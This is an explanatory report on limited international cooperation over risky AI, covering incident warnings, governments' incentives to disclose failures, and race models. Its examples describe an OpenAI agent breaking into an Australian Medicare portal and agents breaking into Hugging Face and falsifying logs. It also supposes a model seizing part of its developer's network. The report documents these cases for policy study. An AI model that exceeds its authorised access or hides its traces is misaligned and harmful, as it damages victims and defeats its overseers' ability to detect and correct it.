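# Limited cooperation between countries on risky technology: sharing warnings and acting together when a project goes wrong

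## What is limited cooperation, and how does it differ from global governance?

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent (a program that carries out computer tasks largely by itself) belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI first warned an Australian agency on 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). No agreed procedure set out who had to tell whom. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic later acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their own discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

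Limited cooperation is an arrangement in which states keep control of their own technology but agree on specific duties to each other, such as warning, consultation or help in an accident. Global governance goes further, with common binding rules on developing the technology and an international body to verify or enforce them. The distinction matters most between rivals, who seldom let foreigners inspect or restrain their most valuable projects but may still want to hear quickly when a rival's project goes wrong. A project here is any effort by a state or company to develop or run a risky technology, from a nuclear reactor to the training of an advanced AI model. States have decades of practice with limited cooperation on nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and encounters at sea, but very little on AI.

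### The ladder of cooperation

The eight rungs below run roughly in order of how much control over its own projects a state gives up.

1. No contact. A government keeps an accident to itself and others learn of it from the press, from their own instruments or from the damage. The Soviet Union said nothing in public about the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 until Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation.
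2. Notification. One government officially warns another, or an international body, that an incident has occurred. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents, in the near-identical statements that appear in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was still speaking of the channel as work in progress, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026).
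3. Exchange of safety information. States tell each other how projects can fail and how to prevent or contain the failure. Bessent said that the two countries also plan to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.
4. Consultation. Officials meet to compare their views of a danger, with no duty to act on what they hear. The September agreement set up a dialogue of this kind on the risks and benefits of AI.
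5. Help on request. A state in difficulty asks, and others send experts or equipment. A 1986 convention on nuclear accidents lets a stricken country call for such help directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).
6. Joint response. Two or more states act together to contain an incident, limit its harm or investigate it. Israeli and Jordanian responders have rehearsed this for an earthquake and developed a joint operating procedure, a precedent that *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) recommends to those who now have to deal with runaway AI agents.
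7. Common rules. States accept the same binding duties on how they or their companies develop the technology. The European Union's AI Act does this for its member states.
8. International authority. A standing body checks compliance or enforces it, as the IAEA does when its inspectors account for nuclear material.

Everything from notification to joint response counts as limited cooperation. Common rules on development and an authority to police them make up comprehensive governance.

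Whether a duty is legally binding does not determine whether it is limited cooperation or global governance. A treaty that required every country to report AI accidents within two days would be binding and universal, but it would still be limited cooperation because each country could go on building what it liked. The EU combines reporting duties with rules on development. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. Rival countries could adopt these deadlines without adopting the rules on development.

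Summit declarations are harder to classify. Governments at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 endorsed cooperation on AI safety, as did China's Shanghai Declaration of 2024, but *Physical AI* (2026) points out that these texts state an intention to cooperate more closely without binding anyone to do so. An understanding between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in November 2026, that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, is also hard to classify. It resembles a common rule in substance, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent reported it in a television interview and no written statement from the talks contains it.

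Some researchers have begun to measure countries' progress on intermediate forms of cooperation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses whether each country's computer emergency team belongs to an international network, whether the country has signed an information-sharing agreement that explicitly covers AI, and whether since 2024 it has issued warnings jointly with foreign institutions or joined multinational exercises with an AI scenario. Memberships and signatures are easy to count, but they are weak evidence of whether a warning would arrive in time.

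### Harm across borders

Countries cooperate on risky technology because a project in one country can hurt people in another. Economists call such harm an externality, and it leads governments to spend too little on preventing it. Suppose a safeguard costs a country $40 million and lowers the expected damage from its project by $100 million, of which $30 million would have fallen at home. A government that counts only its own losses would reject the safeguard because it would spend $40 million to save $30 million, even though the world as a whole would gain $60 million. In general, such a government buys a safeguard of cost *c* and benefit *b* only when *c* is less than *sb*, where *s* is the share of the damage that falls on its own territory. As that share falls, the government rejects more safeguards that would be worth their cost to the world as a whole.

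Competition makes matters worse because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes, institutions that would prefer stronger safeguards fear losing ground to faster ones. In the example, adopting the safeguard then means giving up a lead as well as spending $40 million.

Limited cooperation addresses only part of this problem. A prompt warning lets the neighbour disconnect a system or close a border and avoid some of the $70 million of damage that would otherwise have reached it. The warning does not make the accident less likely, but exchanging safety information can, because a country that learns from another's failure gets its safeguards more cheaply. Neither measure changes *s*. Only a rule, a liability or a payment would make the first government count its neighbour's losses as its own.

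What a government should warn about depends partly on the difference between incidents and near misses. An incident is an event in which a project causes serious harm or escapes its operators' control. A near miss is an event that could have led to serious harm but didn't, either because someone stopped it or by luck. The Medicare case has elements of both. Before the agent turned to the Medicare portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian body, the Institute of Health and Welfare. Taken alone, the failed attempt would be a near miss, and it would be useful to hear about because the same behaviour succeeded against the next target.

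Near misses can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt, but often only the operator knows about them, and an operator who reports one risks being blamed for something that did no damage. The Australian government's review of the Medicare case therefore recommended exploring protections for reporting incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks sharing such information second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

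The victim of an intrusion often can't tell whether it was an accident or a deliberate attack. An AI agent that runs commands on a government server without permission does what a human spy would do. If the intrusion comes from a rival's territory, officials may assume it was deliberate and retaliate. A country that notifies the victim is therefore making a claim about intent as well as reporting technical facts, and the recipient has to decide whether to believe it. Nobody expects an attacker to announce an attack, so a duty to notify works for accidents and for crimes that neither government wanted, such as the theft of a dangerous model by a third party.

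Arrangements also differ in how many countries take part. A bilateral one, like the US–China channel, can be quick to set up and can cover the two countries whose misunderstanding would be most dangerous. Small groups form among countries that already trust each other or want the same thing. *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that Australia joined a declaration by 22 countries in September 2026. The declaration proposes compulsory checks of models before launch, independent evaluation and the exchange of data on serious incidents, but does not yet set uniform rules or penalties. Universal arrangements are open to every state, usually through a United Nations body, and so include countries that small groups would not invite. They are slow to negotiate, but a shared hub makes it simpler to connect many countries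 that need warning. Linking every pair among 22 countries would take 231 two-way links, compared with 22 to link each country to one hub.

### What is different about AI

Most existing arrangements were developed for dangerous technology that governments ran themselves or licensed closely. The Soviet state owned the reactor at Chernobyl, and navies command their own submarines. But private companies run the leading AI projects. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that these companies also control most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and that governments cannot coordinate a response to threats they cannot see. A promise between two governments to warn each other is therefore of little use until each has a way to get information from its own frontier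 developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Australia plans to introduce a law on this in 2027. Foreign governments get the information less directly, because the developer tells its own government, which then tells the others.

Software also spreads differently. Fallout thins out with distance and a virus needs a host who moves, but a program can copy itself to another continent in seconds without degrading. WannaCry, a self-spreading ransomware program, reached computers in about 150 countries within days in May 2017. The most capable AI models are far larger and need specialised chips, so a whole model could not spread as easily. An AI agent can still do harm abroad without copying itself. The one in the Medicare case sent its instructions through the portal's public interface. Location is therefore a poor guide to who needs a warning. After a reactor accident, the neighbours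 downwind need one first, whereas an AI agent's victims may be anywhere with an internet connection.

Finally, the cause may stay unclear for days or longer. Scientists can trace radioactive fallout through its mix of isotopes and the wind direction, but the traces of a software intrusion could come from many different culprits. Australian systems had failed to detect the breach of the Medicare portal, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Even after OpenAI's email explained what its model had done, the agency took five days, until 15 September, to confirm the weakness. OpenAI had found the episode only in a retrospective review of what Information Age describes as billions of agent runs, and had recorded it by 12 August, almost two months after the event. An arrangement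 that waits for certainty about the cause would have produced no warning in that time, but warning earlier will cause some false alarms.

### The case for starting small

Those who favour partial arrangements disagree about whether anything larger should follow. Wilkinson and colleagues think it should, but not yet. They describe a deadlock in which the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty, since it can regulate at home if it chooses, and China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to training processes and confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Other countries worry about losing access to the technology, and international institutions lack enforcement powers. In the view of Wilkinson and colleagues, rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. Their precedents include Chernobyl,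 which led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and new capital rules for banks.

In Chatham House's case studies, governance after a crisis worked best where institutions, expertise and monitoring already existed, so it recommends building these in advance. States would draft treaties now and keep them ready. The main obligations would be fixed, and the other components would be modular so that states could adapt them to the crisis. States would also open back-channels between decision-makers and give AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, a formal role in emergencies. Allies that already share intelligence would be the first to form rapid-response teams of technical experts.

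The historical argument is weaker than the practical advice. People remember the crises that led to new institutions, but a list of them cannot show how often a crisis leads to nothing. The paper describes the response to COVID-19 as disjointed and concedes that crises have not reliably produced good governance. Its best example of a treaty ready for use, the 2016 Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases, was in draft for years before it became politically feasible, and its adoption did not require a disaster. The US–China agreement of September 2026 followed a summer of AI incidents that alarmed governments and companies but fell well short of catastrophe, which suggests that more limited forms of cooperation may be achievable sooner than more ambitious ones. The paper grants that limited coordination is possible in narrow domains, which is consistent with this.

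Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts a "regime complex" for AI, a set of overlapping international arrangements with different members and purposes and no one in overall charge. Climate policy already works this way, with a framework convention, a scientific panel, funds, development banks and coalitions of cities. The paper gives three reasons to expect the same for AI. First, work on subjects ranging from scientific assessment to military use has to advance at the same time, and no single body suits them all. Second, membership can vary by subject, so a few capable countries can move ahead where a universal forum would stall. Third, progress doesn't have to wait for treaties, which will be impossible to negotiate on many AI questions for some time.

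The model also has drawbacks. With nobody in charge, some tasks get done twice and others not at all, and a government that dislikes one forum can turn to another or set up a rival. The paper cites cyberspace as a warning, because discord among the major powers led to extreme fragmentation there. This is a concern for applying the model to AI incidents, since many of them will be cyber incidents.

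Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues are more enthusiastic in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Brookings Institution, 2025). They consider a central body premature and unsuited to a technology that changes so fast, and they prefer a "network of networks" modelled on the internet. Data on the internet can take many routes, so one failed link does not stop the traffic. They argue that many overlapping forums similarly give governance redundancy and room for experiment, and that those that fail do limited damage. They expect the deepest cooperation among like-minded allies and only narrow common ground between the United States and China.

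The analogy is persuasive for research and technical standards but fits emergency warnings less well. Routers forward packets automatically, but a warning sent to the wrong office waits until someone reads it. OpenAI's email about Medicare went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach. More inboxes would not have helped, but a loose network can still carry warnings as long as each country names one focal point, an office that sends and receives them at any hour.

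Others think that only binding global rules, with a body able to enforce them, will do.

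## Why would a government admit that its own project has gone wrong?

A duty to warn, legally binding or not, works only if governments are willing to report their own failures, often before anyone else has noticed them. A government that admits an incident may face trade restrictions, claims for damages and blame at home. If its project broke into foreign computers, the government may also struggle to convince the victim that nobody ordered an attack. It can avoid these consequences by staying silent, as long as the incident remains secret.

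### A simple model of the choice

The model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Disclosing an incident costs a government *D* and brings outside help worth *A*. Concealing it costs nothing if the secret holds and *F* if others find out, which happens with probability *p*. *F* includes whatever restrictions disclosure would have brought, plus the lost trust and any penalty for hiding the incident. The government does better to disclose when

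*D* − *A* < *pF*.

If *D* is 10, *A* is 3 and *F* is 20, disclosure brings a net loss of 7, so the government discloses only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 7/20, or 0.35. The table shows how this threshold changes when one of the numbers does.

| | *D* | *A* | *F* | Discloses if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 3 | 20 | 0.35 |
| Disclosure costs half as much | 5 | 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
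| Help is worth 5 more | 10 | 8 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Exposure costs twice as much | 10 | 3 | 40 | 0.175 |

Other countries can therefore encourage disclosure by reducing the harm it does to the government that discloses, by offering more help, or by getting better at detecting incidents. The first two lower the threshold, and once the help outweighs the harm, a government should disclose even if nobody would ever find out. Better detection raises *p* towards the threshold without changing the threshold itself. Harsher punishment for concealment also lowers the threshold, but it has no effect if the government feels sure of keeping its secret.

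In practice, officials act on their own estimate of *p*, which may be too optimistic. The minister who decides to conceal the problem may also have left office by the time the truth comes out, so that a successor bears *F*. How much a government loses by disclosing depends largely on how other countries react. They can promise in advance to react mildly, but a government that has just learned of a danger has good reason to protect its own people first.

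### What research on disease outbreaks adds

Economists have studied this choice most closely for infectious disease. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models a government that has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. If it reports, the World Health Organization (WHO) may send medical help, but trading partners may restrict trade and travel. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned Peruvian food, and the country lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity.

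The authors worked out the mathematics in two drafts, Malani and Laxminarayan (2006) and Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), both titled *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*. In its simplest form, their condition is that a country reports when

*S* ≤ (*r*₀ − *r*₁)*E*.

*S* is the cost of the trade sanctions that follow a report, *E* is what a full epidemic would cost the country, and *r*₀ and *r*₁ are the probabilities that the outbreak becomes an epidemic without and with WHO's help. Suppose that *E* is 100 and that help cuts the probability from 0.30 to 0.10. The help is then worth 20, and the country reports if it expects sanctions to cost no more than that. A country with good hospitals might cut the probability to 0.15 by itself. Outside help would then be worth only 5, and the country would stay silent if it expected sanctions to cost 10.

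Countries with leading AI industries are like the country with good hospitals. A model's developer usually knows more about it than any foreign expert, so an offer of technical advice is unlikely to persuade the developer's government to report an incident. Help would be more useful if it were something the country could not do alone, such as shutting down servers abroad where a runaway agent was running.

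Their condition includes no penalty for being caught hiding an outbreak. Hiding one harms a country by making an epidemic more likely, and nobody can hide an epidemic. The 2006 draft considers punishing countries that suffer an epidemic without having reported the outbreak, but finds the threat weak. By then other countries have already restricted trade to protect themselves, so further sanctions add little, and few governments want to punish a country whose people are dying. Threatening to withdraw development aid would be stronger, but donors would first have to provide the aid.

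An AI incident can differ from an outbreak on both counts. If an agent does all its damage abroad, as in the Medicare case, its home country is unharmed and has less reason to ask for help. Other governments would also have fewer qualms about punishing it. The decision to disclose such an incident therefore depends more on *p* and *F* than the decision to disclose an outbreak does.

Sanctions can also encourage reporting if they begin before a country has reported anything. Trading partners often cut back trade because they fear an unreported outbreak. Malani and Laxminarayan note that French poultry consumption fell by 20% in 2006 before anyone had found bird flu in France. If these "preemptive" sanctions cost a silent country *R*, and sanctions after a report cost *S*, reporting adds only *S* − *R* to its losses. With sanctions of 30 after a report and help worth 20, a country would keep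 quiet. If it were already losing 12 to preemptive sanctions, reporting would cost it only 18 more, which is less than the help is worth, so it would report. Similarly, a government whose AI products other countries already avoid has less to lose by admitting an incident.

The effect of better detection is less certain than in the simple model and depends on who does the detecting. When a country's own tests improve, a positive result becomes more convincing, so trading partners react to it more harshly. Silence also becomes more reassuring, so preemptive sanctions fall. In the example, *S* might rise to 35 and *R* fall to 8, which would make the penalty for reporting 27 and deter the country again. But better tests also make medical help more useful, because less of it goes to false alarms, so overall they could either encourage or discourage reporting. Rumours, press leaks and other informal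 sources are less likely to discourage it, because they make others suspect a country that has said nothing.

A country that does not intend to report outbreaks has little reason to look for them. Paying for its surveillance does not solve this. In the 2006 draft, each dollar of an unconditional subsidy generally replaces a dollar the country would have spent itself, and its decision whether to report stays the same. Similarly, OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old agent runs, and AI developers may do fewer such reviews if they have to report whatever they find.

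Malani and Laxminarayan suggest that WHO could offer to audit countries' test results. Suppose four countries have a 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% chance of an outbreak. Trading partners who cannot tell them apart treat each as a 25% risk. The countries at 10% and 20% gain from an audit because it shows they are safer than that. Trading partners then treat the other two as 35% risks, so the country at 30% also gains from an audit, and only the country at 40% still refuses. The argument holds only if everyone believes the auditor and an audit does the country no other harm. The second condition would be hard to ensure for AI because inspectors might learn how a rival country builds its models.

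The paper also warns that its analysis treats the probability of an outbreak as outside a country's control. If a country can prevent outbreaks, the promise of generous help for reporting one may make it less careful. This concern is stronger for AI than for most diseases, because AI developers have much control over how safely they train and test their models.

### South Africa and the Omicron variant

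South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus on 24 November 2021, and two days later an expert group met to assess it, according to WHO's *Classification of Omicron (B.1.1.529)* (2021). The Economist's *The Omicron variant and travel bans are hurting southern Africa* (2021) reports that Britain stopped flights from South Africa within hours of the scientists' announcement. By 13 December, 90 countries had imposed travel bans on South Africa, according to IATA's *Swift air travel recovery in South Africa as restrictions ease*. Tourism Update's *Southern Africa hit hardest by Omicron restrictions* reports that researchers at Georgetown University counted 221 national travel policies against South Africa and six of its neighbours in three weeks, and found that governments rarely tied these measures to specific criteria.

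A survey of just over 600 tourism and hospitality businesses, reported in Travel News' *Inbound tourism’s loss is over R1bn*, put the bookings lost in one weekend at more than 1 billion rand (about €55 million). The businesses expected to lose 78% of their trade between December and March if the bans stayed. International arrivals fell by 33% from November to December, according to Tourism Update's *December’s tourism numbers hit by Omicron*, though they were still 24% higher than in December 2020. These figures do not separate the effect of the bans from that of travellers' fear of the variant. EU countries took South Africa off their red lists only after the peak of the tourist season, a delay the South African Government complained about.

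In the simple model, *D* was high and *A* was low, since foreign help could not have contained a variant that was already spreading. But *p* was close to 1, because laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had sequenced the same variant that month and others would soon have found it in travellers. South Africa would have gained a few days at most by staying silent. The case also differs from the model in that no single government weighed all the consequences. The scientists who found the variant shared their results at once, while hotels and tour operators bore most of the cost.

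According to Inquirer's *South Africa dismayed at 'punishment' for honesty over Omicron variant*, Tulio de Oliveira, the virologist who announced the discovery of Omicron, complained that "sometimes one gets punished for being transparent", and the South African government feared that other countries would stop reporting new variants. There is little direct evidence that other countries did stop. *Determining Gaps in Publicly Shared SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance Data* found that the number of virus sequences submitted to public databases doubled from the period of the earlier Delta variant to that of Omicron. This makes a general shift towards secrecy unlikely, but sequencing technology was also improving, and a few governments could have become more cautious even as the total rose.

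Better evidence on deterrence comes from *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014), which examined meningitis reports to WHO from 54 African countries. In 1988, after an outbreak during the pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia began requiring pilgrims to be vaccinated against meningitis. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many of them, and governments may have feared that reporting cases would draw attention to their citizens. In the following years, the share of countries reporting any cases fell by an additional five percentage points a year. From 1996, an international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries whose reports showed an epidemic, and the share then rose by about six points a year.

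The decline was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the group of countries with a long history of epidemics. Countries outside the belt could claim to have no cases and be believed, so this fits the idea that governments conceal more when *p* is low. Neither policy applied to measles, and measles reports showed no comparable swings. Relative to measles, however, the fall in meningitis reporting shrinks to 3.4 points a year and is only weakly significant, while the later rise remains clear. The study is therefore stronger evidence that help encourages reporting than that punishment deters it. WHO also standardised its reporting methods at about the time the vaccine scheme began, and Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that such data cannot prove causes.

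Governments are unlikely to give up travel bans altogether, because a ban can work. *Phylogeographic evaluation of the effectiveness of Canadian travel restrictions* estimates that Canada's 2021 ban on flights from India reduced the number of times travellers brought in the Delta variant from about 1,100 to 206. But Omicron was already dominant in Britain by the time the country lifted its ban on 15 December, according to the journal article *Omicron*. Malani and Laxminarayan suggest payments to offset what sanctions cost a country that reports. Such payments lower *D* while still allowing frightened neighbours to close their borders. Countries that expect to exchange AI warnings could similarly agree not to impose new trade restrictions on a state that reports promptly, beyond those needed to contain the incident.

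### When others know but do not say

A government may conceal an incident that a rival already knows about. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that states often want to reveal other states' violations of international rules but hold back because doing so could expose how they found out. A published satellite photograph shows how sharp the satellite's camera is, and a quotation from a private call lets the speakers know that someone was listening. The people being watched may then change their habits, and the source of information is lost. Carnegie and Carson (2020) broaden the argument in their book *Secrets in Global Governance*.

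The dilemma lowers *p*, because exposure requires someone to learn about the incident and then reveal it. If a rival has a 50% chance of learning about an incident and a 40% chance of revealing what it knows, the chance of exposure is 20%. That is below the 35% needed in the first example, so the government conceals the incident.

Carnegie and Carson propose an international body that can receive secret evidence, analyse it and act on it without publishing it. They found that after the IAEA, their main example, became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more with it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. If a similar body for AI raised from 40% to 80% the chance that a rival would pass on what it knew, the chance of exposure would double to 40%, and disclosure would become the better choice.

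This remedy gives the states that supply evidence influence over the body, since they choose which violations it learns about. Its secrecy also conflicts with the openness people expect of international organisations. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, regards intelligence sharing as critical to verifying arms control agreements but notes that it creates risks for both the verifying organisation and the intelligence agencies. A body for AI would also need a way to check the evidence it received. The IAEA can send inspectors to a suspect site, but no international inspectorate has comparable access to AI laboratories. An accused government could also dismiss secret evidence from a rival as an invention.

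### How anyone would find out about an AI incident

The most obvious source is the victim's own records, which can show that someone copied files or ran commands without permission. But these records are unreliable. Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare breach until OpenAI reported it, and the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, as VOA reports. Even with an intact log, investigators may trace the activity only as far as a rented server in a third country, and they can seldom tell from the log which developer's model was involved.

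Outside evaluators, such as AI security institutes and independent testing firms, may discover that a model tends to exceed its instructions. But they usually depend on the developer for access and see a model for a limited time, often shortly before release. They learn how it behaves in their tests, but not what it did during months of training. Confidentiality agreements may also prevent them from telling a foreign government what they found.

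Employees can reveal an incident that left no trace outside the company, but whistleblowers risk dismissal or a lawsuit and, if the project is secret, prison. Few people may know the whole story, so one person's account can be hard to check. Whistleblowers may also come forward months after the event, when their account can still show that a government hid something but is too late to serve as a warning.

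Intelligence agencies can watch data centres from above and intercept messages. A training run that staff stopped in alarm looks much the same from above as one that finished on schedule. An agency could tell the two apart using intercepted messages, but a government would least like to reveal that kind of source.

Outsiders are least likely to discover incidents that happen inside a closed laboratory. Suppose that a model in training takes over part of its developer's own network and staff need a day to regain control. No outside victim has records of the incident, no evaluator has seen the model, and perhaps a dozen employees know what happened. Another developer about to train a similar model would badly want to hear of it. But if the government puts the chance of exposure at 2%, *F* in the first example must exceed 350, instead of 20, before disclosure is the better choice. Threats on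 that scale are hardly credible, so a government will seldom report such an incident unless reporting does it very little harm or brings something valuable in return.

Reporting rules can miss these incidents too. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that American developers write a "national security case" before they release a model. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger, such as helping people to make biological weapons. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakened a claim in the argument, even if it caused no harm, so near misses would count. But the duty covers only models that the public can already use. Ortega acknowledges that developers could in principle write such cases for models they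 use internally. Without that extension, a laboratory accident before release would go unreported. The 24 hours also start only when the developer discovers the event, so a developer that rarely checks its logs would report few events.

### When the company does not tell its own government

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments will need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the US–China channel can carry warnings. Without such systems, a warning reaches the other country only if the company chooses to tell its government and the government chooses to pass the information on. If a company reports half of its serious incidents and its government passes on half of those, the other country learns of a quarter. Even if the government passed on every report, the other country would still miss half of the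 incidents.

Like the government, the company weighs what it could lose by admitting the problem, but its risks are different. It may lose customers and investors, face lawsuits or have to suspend a profitable model. Its government may care far more about an attack on another country than about these losses, or it may also want to keep the problem quiet so that the company stays ahead of foreign rivals.

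Penalties can make companies less forthcoming. The 2006 draft by Malani and Laxminarayan cites two articles by legal scholars on crimes committed by employees. Jennifer Arlen argued that holding firms liable for such crimes may discourage them from reporting, because the report triggers the punishment. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell noted that lower penalties for firms that turn in their employees can remove this effect. Suppose an AI company faces a fine of 10 however the authorities learn of an incident, and they have a 40% chance of discovering it without a report. Reporting costs the company 10 and silence costs it 4 on average, so it stays silent. If the fine for companies that report promptly were 3, reporting would cost less than silence.

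Leniency of this kind does not stop customers or investors from leaving, so companies may also want their reports kept confidential. The government must also want the information. An agreement to notify a rival covers only what the government knows, so a government that dreads giving such notice can keep its domestic reporting rules weak, much as a health ministry can avoid bad news by testing few patients. A developer can sometimes get around an uninformed or unwilling government by warning the foreign victim directly, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, which leaves the home government with nothing to conceal.

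## Which information makes rivals safer, and which makes a race more dangerous?

A government that reports an incident usually reveals something about the project behind it. If an AI agent broke into a well-defended network, the details that help the victim shut it out also show how good the developer's models have become at hacking. Revealing this adds to *D*, the cost of disclosure in the inequality above.

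Such a report can therefore mix safety information with capability information, which is knowledge of how advanced a project is or how to reproduce it. Sharing safety information usually helps both sides, although some of it is also capability information. The effect of sharing capability information depends on how close the race is and how hostile the rivals are.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

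A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. Hostility ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *μ*, measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is small, the teams differ little in capability and cutting corners can easily decide the race.

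Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium in three situations. In a Nash equilibrium, no team would want to change its choice given what the others do. The situations are easiest to follow with two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2.

In the first case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also adds risk to the half of races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(2*e*), though *s* cannot exceed 1. In the example, the formula gives exactly 1, so both teams take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero.

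In the second situation, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. It chooses *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), again capped at 1, which here equals half its capability. A weak team seldom wins, so it has little to lose by making its rare wins more dangerous. The stronger team always wins, and the average chance of disaster over all possible pairs of teams is 33%.

In the third case, everyone knows both capabilities, and the leader's safety depends only on its lead. If the lead is Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to 1. At maximum hostility, the laggard drops all precautions and the leader keeps only the precautions it can take without being overtaken. The average chance of disaster is then 42%.

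Two pairs of teams show why the average risk rises. If the capabilities are 1.2 and 1.0, a leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. Once it knows how close its rival is, it cuts safety to 0.2, and the chance doubles to 80%. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.4, the leader learns that it can choose complete safety and still stay ahead, so the chance of disaster falls from 10% to zero. In this example, knowing the rival's capability adds more risk in close races than it removes in unequal ones.

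The table gives the average chance of disaster for two teams under other assumptions, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Hostility *e* | Maximum capability *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When *μ* doubles from 2 to 4, the risk falls to a quarter if teams know only their own capability, but only to about half if they know both teams' capabilities. Disaster is likely in the first case only if both teams are weak, but in the second it is likely whenever they are close in capability. The last row shows that openness can also be safer. Less hostile teams have less reason to cut corners in a close race, and they still benefit from discovering that a race is unequal.

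A small extension of the model shows why safety information differs from capability information. Suppose the teams share a technique that halves the speed they lose by taking precautions, making each team's score *c* − *s*/2. This ranks the teams in the same order as 2*c* − *s*, so they behave as if *μ* had doubled. With *e* = 1 and starting from *μ* = 2, the risk falls from 33% to 8%, or from 42% to 23% if capabilities are public. Capability information that helps only the weaker team can raise the risk. If a leak raised the weaker team's capability in the unequal pair from 0.4 to 1.6, and both teams knew it, the lead would shrink from 1.4 to 0.2 and the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 80%.

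The safest column of the table, in which teams don't know their own capability, is now the least realistic. Armstrong and colleagues thought it was close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers who now test each new model against common benchmarks know much more about where they stand. The practical choice is therefore between the last two columns, and comparing them depends on the assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win.

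### When openness helps

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption. In their model, research involves luck, and the probability that the first of two states wins is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the two scores and *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. If a state leads by 0.2, it wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6 and 98% when *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and his co-authors.

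In a simulation with hostility at 0.9 and *μ* at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* was above about 6, and safer below that. Two states that know they are close cut safety because a small gain in speed could win them the race. As luck matters more, the same sacrifice improves their chances less, so they soon restore their precautions. States that know only their own capability restore theirs more slowly, because much of the risk comes from weak states that expect to lose unless they take risks. If luck decides almost everything, no state cuts safety in either case.

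This suggests that openness helps most in the early stages of research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and is most dangerous near the end of the race. The danger also depends on how decisive governments believe a lead would be, as well as on how decisive it would really be. Emery-Xu and his co-authors warn that hype about rapid, certain progress can add needless risk, since a government that thinks a lead of a few weeks will settle the race has a strong reason to skip tests.

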